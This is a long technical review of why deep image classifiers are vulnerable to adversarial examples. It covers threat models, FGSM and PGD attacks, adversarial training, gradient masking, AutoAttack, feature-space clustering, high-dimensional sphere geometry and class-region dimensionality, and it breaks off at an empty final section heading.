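# Why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: feature geometry, class clustering and the accuracy-robustness trade-off

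## Adversarial examples, features and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person would not. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. An image classifier, now usually a deep neural network, turns pixel values into one score per class (a logit) and picks the class with the highest score. Such networks are very accurate on ordinary test images, but in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint to notice could make a network misclassify an image. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they tested, as Jetley, Lord and Torr recount in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018).

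Researchers still disagree about why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The cause may be the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions, or the features that networks learn from their training data. It may also be the task itself, if a classifier has to give up some accuracy to become robust. One possible remedy is to train a network so that each class forms a tight cluster, far from the others. To judge these ideas, researchers need some agreement on what counts as a small change to an input, what the attacker knows, and how far to trust a measurement of robustness.

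### What the attacker may change and know

An attacker allowed to change an image without limit could replace a dog with a cat. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. They argue that without a threat model, no experiment could prove the defence wrong. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

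Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the usual definition as follows. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is a point x′ with

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y.$$

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The two most common are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixel values or small changes to all of them.

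The two budgets allow different changes, so robustness under one norm is little evidence of robustness under the other. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Common budgets on it are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could change a single number by 0.5, half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

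Neither norm measures what people see. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, treats the norm as a stand-in for perceptibility, which is itself subjective. Large budgets make no sense, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a network that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

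The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. That includes the weights, so the attacker can compute the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can attack it in two ways. One is to send queries with many altered versions of a picture, observe the scores or just the labels that come back, and keep the alterations that help. The other, called transfer, is to make adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real one. Transfer works because an example that fools one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training data.

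White-box attacks are the standard test because an attacker who has the weights can also do everything a black-box attacker can. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which restates these rules, warns that a defence that holds up only in black-box tests may depend on keeping the model secret rather than on robustness.

### The first explanation: many small pushes in one direction

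Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The argument starts with a single linear unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. A perturbation δ changes this output by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, where each input can change by at most ε, the attacker does best by raising inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. This raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εan for n inputs with an average absolute weight a. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the budget per input stays fixed.

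If all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation is 55 times as effective, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under attack.

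A deep network is not one linear unit, but over a short distance its loss (the number that training tries to make small) may behave like one, with the gradient in the place of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. It needs one gradient computation and one step.

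Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, fit the account well. They used ε = 0.25. A purely linear classifier of 3s and 7s had an error of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM images, so the failure does not require depth. A deep network built from piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% error), whereas training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%. The account also helps explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

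There are good objections to the linear account. Many modern networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space and bend where the regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that the assumption behind the linear account is false. That seems right for strict linearity, but the arithmetic above only needs the small pushes to keep adding up, which they can do across many bends if the slope changes little at each. Tanay and Griffin, whose case Jetley and colleagues summarise, also disputed the linear account, using toy problems. They attributed adversarial examples to the angle at which the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, cuts the data manifold (the lower-dimensional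 surface near which natural inputs are assumed to lie). The linear account is best read as explaining how a tiny change can have a large effect. It leaves open why training produces weights that make the effect so easy to get.

### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

One long step can overshoot if the loss bends inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied instead on projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

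$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed budget. For ℓ∞, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times.

PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. In the same experiments, the perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image as the perturbation budget grew, which limits how far the linear account applies.

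The attack also supplies a way to train. Ordinary training picks weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training picks weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, training alternates between generating PGD examples against the current weights and updating the weights on those examples. With a large perturbation budget, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. PGD training also failed when networks were too small, and they assigned every image to the same class.

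On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at ε = 8/255 gave Mądry and colleagues a network with a clean accuracy (the share of unchanged test images that it classified correctly) of 87.3%. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. This loss of clean accuracy alongside a gain in robustness is the accuracy-robustness trade-off. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, depended heavily on the attack:

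| Attack on the same network | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, made on a copy with ordinary training | Transfer | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, made on a second adversarially trained copy | Transfer | 64.2% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD | White-box | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD | White-box | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network. Testing with FGSM alone would have given 56.1%, and testing only with transfer from an ordinary network would have shown almost no weakness.

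### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that have no adversarial example within the budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples that a better attack would find, but any it does find prove that the image is vulnerable. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. Random sampling does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

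A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label a network gives to a particular image. The share of images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Occasionally the two bounds nearly meet. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. For most networks the gap is far wider, because certificates tend to be loose or take a lot of computation, and the published figure is the accuracy under whichever attack the researchers ran.

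That figure most often misleads because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways a defence's design can cause it. A step with no usable derivative, such as some kinds of image clean-up before classification, breaks the gradient. Randomness inside the network makes any single gradient unreliable. Very long chains of computation make gradients vanish or explode. The researchers then built attacks that get around each problem, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

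Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success rate, and even an unlimited budget fails to bring it to 100%. Any of these is a reason to suspect masking, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes the checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. Masking also varies in degree, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring it that way.

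Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune for each new defence. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a targeted loss, the "difference of logits ratio", aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
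- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are deliberately varied because a defence that stops one often does not stop another.

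The second loss, the logit ratio, deals with a form of masking that can arise by accident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every label the same but raises the network's confidence to almost exactly 100%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The logit ratio divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3% had an accuracy of 79.67% under cross-entropy APGD and 40.22% under the full ensemble.

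AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of nearly every defence that Croce and Hein tested. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so most of its robustness was real. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its results are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

### Features, margins and why tight clusters prove nothing

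Each hidden layer of a deep network turns an input x into a list of activations, called its features φ(x), which are the coordinates of a point in that layer's feature space. The last hidden layer gets the most attention because the logits are usually a linear function of its features, so the boundaries between classes are flat there. Within-class distance is how far the features of one class typically lie from their average, and a small value means high intra-class compactness. Between-class distance is how far apart the averages of different classes lie, and a large value means high inter-class separation.

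Margin is the distance to the decision boundary, measured in either input space or feature space. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define the input margin as the ℓ2 length of the smallest change to x that alters the label. This margin can vary greatly with the direction of the change. In a network they trained on 100-dimensional data whose two classes differed along a single direction, the median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 12.36 when the change had to be perpendicular to it. The feature margin m is the distance in feature space from φ(x) to the nearest point at which the label changes.

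Robustness is a matter of input margin, because the attacker changes pixels and not activations. To get from one margin to the other one needs the Lipschitz constant L of the feature map, the largest factor by which φ can stretch the distance between two inputs. (From here on L means this constant and not the loss.) For any x and x′,

$$\|\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|.$$

Suppose that the input change is smaller than m/L. Then the features move by less than L × m/L = m. The nearest point with a different label is m away, so the features cannot have reached it and the label stays the same. Hence

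$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{L}.$$

Zhao proves the same result for logits. If the true class's logit exceeds each rival's by more than ε times the Lipschitz constant of that difference, no perturbation of size ε or less changes the prediction. A large m/L guarantees robustness, but a small m/L does not show that the network is fragile, because L measures the most that φ stretches distances anywhere, and φ may stretch them far less near the inputs of interest. Zhao warns that such global constants are often much too loose.

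A loss function that pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart in feature space affects m but does not constrain L. In a one-dimensional example, one class occupies the inputs from −0.1 to −0.05 and the other occupies those from 0.05 to 0.1, with the decision boundary at 0. The gap between the classes is 0.1, twice the width of either class. The feature φ(x) = tanh(100x), a steep S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, sends the first class to values within 0.0001 of −1 and the second to values within 0.0001 of 1. In feature space, the gap is about 22,000 times the width of a class, so the classes are compact and well separated by any measure. But the boundary in input space is still at 0, so an input at 0.05 is still 0.05 away from it.

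The guarantee even gets weaker. With the raw input as the feature, m is 0.05 and L is 1, so m/L equals the true margin of 0.05. With tanh(100x), m rises to almost 1, but L rises to 100, the slope of the curve at the boundary, so m/L falls to about 0.01. To change the class, an attacker has to cross the same steep part of the curve that separates the clusters.

The same curve can mask gradients. Its slope is 100 at the boundary, 0.018 at an input of 0.05 and less than a millionth at 0.1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope at 0.1 is exactly 0 and FGSM would not move the input. Tight clusters can therefore raise measured robust accuracy without raising true robust accuracy.

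In real networks, a small change to an image can move its features from one class to another. Jetley and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sabour, Cao and their co-workers altered an image, keeping the change small in the ℓ∞ norm, so that its features approached those of a chosen image from another class. The network nearly always assigned the altered image to that class, and the image's features looked like those of an ordinary member of it.

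Scale alone can also make separation look better. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 moves the classes 1,000 times as far apart, but m and L grow by the same factor, so m/L doesn't change. The ratio of between-class distance to within-class distance is a better measure because scale doesn't affect it. But in the tanh example, a ratio of this kind rose from 2 to 22,000 while the input margin stayed at 0.05.

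## Two concentric spheres: what high dimension explains

In the linear account, small changes to thousands of input coordinates add up. A stronger claim is that, because of high-dimensional geometry, any classifier that makes errors at all has an error close to almost every input. The exact distribution of natural images is unknown, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the claim on an artificial problem that they could analyse completely, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*).

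### Rare errors that are always nearby

The inputs are points in a 500-dimensional space. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so a perfect classifier exists.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so its true class never changes. The attack still found errors. The nearest error it found to a random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

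A simpler network shows how errors can be rare yet close to typical points. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients lay outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million points. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 directions, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, which was within the range. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the directions with coefficients above 1.

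### The theorem, and a bound for a 1% error rate

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and d the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model in n dimensions, d is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n. They also find that the best achievable value is close to

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

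Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lowest fraction q of a normal distribution.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. Among all error regions of a given area, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. Even a cap is close to most points because of concentration of measure, which means that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near the equator, whichever direction one picks as the pole. The squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. Most points are therefore within a few hundredths of the equator, and a cap of any reasonable size begins not far above it.

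For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the average distance to an error is at most about 0.104. On a sphere in three dimensions, by contrast, a point on the equator is 1.27 away from a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the area. To double the average distance to 0.208 in 500 dimensions, a model would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

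Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes, and the measured distances were all close to this optimum. On this task, then, adversarial examples are about as far away as they can be for a given error rate, so they are not a sign of a badly shaped boundary. Only reducing the error rate would move them much farther away.

### Zero error, and errors just off the surface

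Under the theorem, a network can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors at all. The squaring network achieved this with unlimited training data, and every coefficient ended up in the right range. But when the researchers started it from a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors. The training loss measures average performance, so reducing it can move the network away from a perfect solution.

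A network can classify every point on the spheres correctly and still not be robust. The theorem covers only errors on the sphere, but an attacker who changes pixels can leave the data manifold. A squaring network with a coefficient of exactly 1 makes no errors on the inner sphere, but its decision boundary touches that sphere, and the smallest step outwards from where they touch changes the label.

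Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples through steps off the data manifold. They model each class as a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space. The difference, d − k, is the codimension. To be robust at budget ε, a classifier must be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a d-dimensional tube, but the training data lie on the manifold and provide little information about the d − k directions that lead off it. The two spheres have a codimension of only 1.

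To vary the codimension, they placed two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension, setting the extra coordinates to zero for every data point. The robustness of ordinarily trained networks fell steadily as the codimension grew. The FGSM perturbations also pointed off the circles. At codimension 10, 97% of them were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% of random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but this isn't evidence of a preference for perpendicular directions, because nearly all random directions in so large a space are also within 10° of perpendicular.

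Adversarial training doesn't easily cover the tube either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training points cover a share of the tube that shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. In one test, they used two flat squares with sides of 20, set 2 apart, with 225 training points on each. With ε = 1, their formula limits the coverage to about 3.5% in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. Networks that they trained adversarially at ε = 1 still had adversarial examples within that distance, and at smaller and smaller distances as the codimension rose.

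Low coverage leaves the network unconstrained in the rest of the tube, but a classifier that extended each label straight outwards would still be right there. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, does roughly that, and it was perfectly robust on the squares at every codimension tested. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reports a similar result for the most accurate classifier possible on images generated from a few hidden variables. The risk that an attack would overturn a correct label fell to zero as the number of pixels per hidden variable grew. High codimension therefore gives a boundary many directions in which it can go wrong, but whether it does depends on how the classifier learns.

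### Tilted boundaries

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes one way learning can bring the boundary too close to the data. If the data vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, a flat boundary can tilt along the low-variance direction and pass very close to the data with almost no effect on accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the variances are 1 and one millionth. Turning the line perpendicular to the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. By trigonometry, the same turn shrinks the distance from a typical point to the boundary to less than a sixth of its original value.

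Overfitting can cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST and varied the regularisation, which here penalises large weights. With strong regularisation, the weights pointed within about 4° of the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83°, the classifier overfitted, and the adversarial perturbations became small and looked like noise. They suspect that a nonlinear version of this happens in deep networks, but didn't test this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

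Tanay and Griffin also argue that high dimension is not sufficient for adversarial examples. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to make a linear classifier misclassify 99% of the images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, and was just as visible as before. They then built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. To reach the boundary of their linear classifier, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

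High dimension also seems unnecessary, since tilting needs only one direction of low variance and could happen in two dimensions. But as in the linear account, high dimension does explain why random noise so rarely crosses a boundary so close to the data.

### Real images are not spheres

Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem could not carry over to MNIST. They constructed an error region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry requires. Most of the variation in MNIST lies along about 100 of its 784 directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in every direction. They estimated that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had errors at an average distance of 5.0, with an error rate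 of 1.4%. It was far more robust than the ordinary network without being more accurate, which couldn't happen on the spheres.

More general impossibility results have the same weak point, which is what they assume about the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs in the unit cube, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the density of a class never exceeds some number U (evenly spread images would have a density of 1), and that the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result for the ℓ2 norm. A random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

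$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the formula guarantees that a perturbation of at most ε = 1 can get more than 99% of its images misclassified. But if a class of CIFAR-10 images is spread evenly over a smaller box, in which each of the 3,072 pixel values covers only half its range, U is 2 to the power 3,072. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is nearly half the cube's diagonal of about 55.

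Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. They prove that enlarging MNIST images by repeating pixels doesn't change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. They also found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to attack than those trained on MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the two datasets have almost the same dimension.

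*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed random numbers. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, its bound implies that perturbations of at most 10% of the typical length of an image (its ℓ2 norm) can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to fool ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. Even the best network was 50 times less robust than the bound allows, so the bound explains little of the measured vulnerability.

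Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small part of the input space. If every class does, and these regions are well separated, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no general way to learn it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated concentration of measure directly on image benchmarks and concluded that it is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on those benchmarks.

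Dimension still matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, so that only the number of pixels changed. At higher resolutions, each class occupied a smaller share of the input space, so real images fit the assumptions of the impossibility theorems less well. Yet attacks became consistently easier across a range of architectures. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks cause this. The networks may be partly responsible, since Daniely (2025) proves in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that various kinds of convolutional networks have adversarial examples even with random weights, before any training.

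### Changing one suspected cause at a time

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the suspected causes with controlled tests, using FGSM as the attack. Penalising large weights, to weaken the effect of linearity, lowered networks' confidence in their wrong answers but had no clear effect on accuracy. Dropping the rule that the class probabilities must sum to 1 helped against weak attacks but hurt against strong ones. Replacing the final layer with one that has neither linear weights nor this rule preserved much more accuracy, but gradient masking could account for some of the gain, because the new layer uses bell-shaped functions that flatten out.

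Changes to the data had clearer effects. Networks trained on more MNIST classes, from two up to ten, were less robust, even when the total number of training images stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, removing the training images that ten small networks always got wrong improved accuracy under attack but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

The last test concerned the ratio of inter-class to intra-class distance, measured between the input images and not between their features. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

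| Dataset | What defines a class | Inter-class to intra-class distance | Robustness to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | A photo-editing style, applied to varied photographs | Lowest | Lowest |
| Content | The object in the photograph | Probably in between | In between |
| Band | Random noise within one of 11 brightness bands | Highest | Highest |

Robustness followed the ratio, and fell when Li and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap. No loss function can produce this kind of separation, because it cannot move the images. However, the test does not isolate the ratio, because the three datasets differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also only presumed the ratio for the content classes. The brightness bands are also trivially easy to classify. Each band is 24 brightness steps wide, so a classifier that used only average brightness would withstand a change of about 12 steps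 to every pixel, more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. A stronger attack than FGSM might also have narrowed the differences between the networks.

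## How much of image space a network assigns to one class

The theorems about spheres and cubes depend on where natural images lie. But a classifier labels every possible input, and nearly all possible inputs look like random noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to one class, and found that it extends in nearly every direction. They argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if a network's "cat" region reaches almost everywhere, every picture of a dog has a nearby input that the network classifies as a cat.

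### Measuring a class region

They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It contains every input with pixel values between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to the class with confidence above 0.9. They sample it with a procedure similar to PGD, but with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They start from an image of uniform random noise, change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, clip the values to the allowed range, and repeat until the confidence passes 0.9.

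They then estimate the dimension of the region in two ways, from up to a million samples. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λⱼ are the variances of the sample along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). A sample that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others has a ratio of 10. Adding 100 directions with a thousandth of that variance raises the ratio only to 10.2, so it mostly ignores directions in which the sample is thin.

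The other estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension rises. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so this method gives only a lower bound for networks.

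| Network | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small inputs | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size inputs | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

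The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the confidence threshold was 0.8.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined a region for each text as every image whose similarity to it was at least 0.6. That is about twice the similarity usually found between a photograph and a matching caption. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension has little to do with what the text means.

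The comparison with natural images probably exaggerates the gap, because the photographs in a dataset are only some of the images that people would recognise. Most people would still recognise a cat surrounded by a wide border of random noise, and varying the noise would give a set of cat images with a participation ratio far higher than 10.

### From dimension to distance

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject, which they call exponential misalignment. They also write that a region with 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of image space, but this can't be literally true of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, because regions with confidence above 0.9 cannot overlap. A set can also extend in every direction and still have a tiny volume. For example, a cube with sides 0.9 times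 as long as the full image cube's has all 3,072 dimensions but only about one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of the volume.

To connect dimension with distance, they model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

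where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's principal radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each of these directions contributes 1/6. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term counts only the part of that distance that falls outside the ellipsoid.

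With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509, almost as much as the 512 between two random points. When d = D, the first term vanishes. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives an R_eff of 19.3. Since √(3,072/6) is 22.6, the squared distance comes to (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. Their simulation gives about 50, and solving for the nearest point on such an ellipsoid confirms this, giving about 52. The formula's result is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius 19.3, when the ellipsoid is much narrower than that in some directions and a random point tends to lie well outside it there.

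Even a squared distance of 11 is far more than an attacker may use, since a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3. The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. If every radius were 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's region, but the participation ratio does not measure size and would stay the same if a sample were shrunk to a millionth of its width.

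### What starting from noise does to the result

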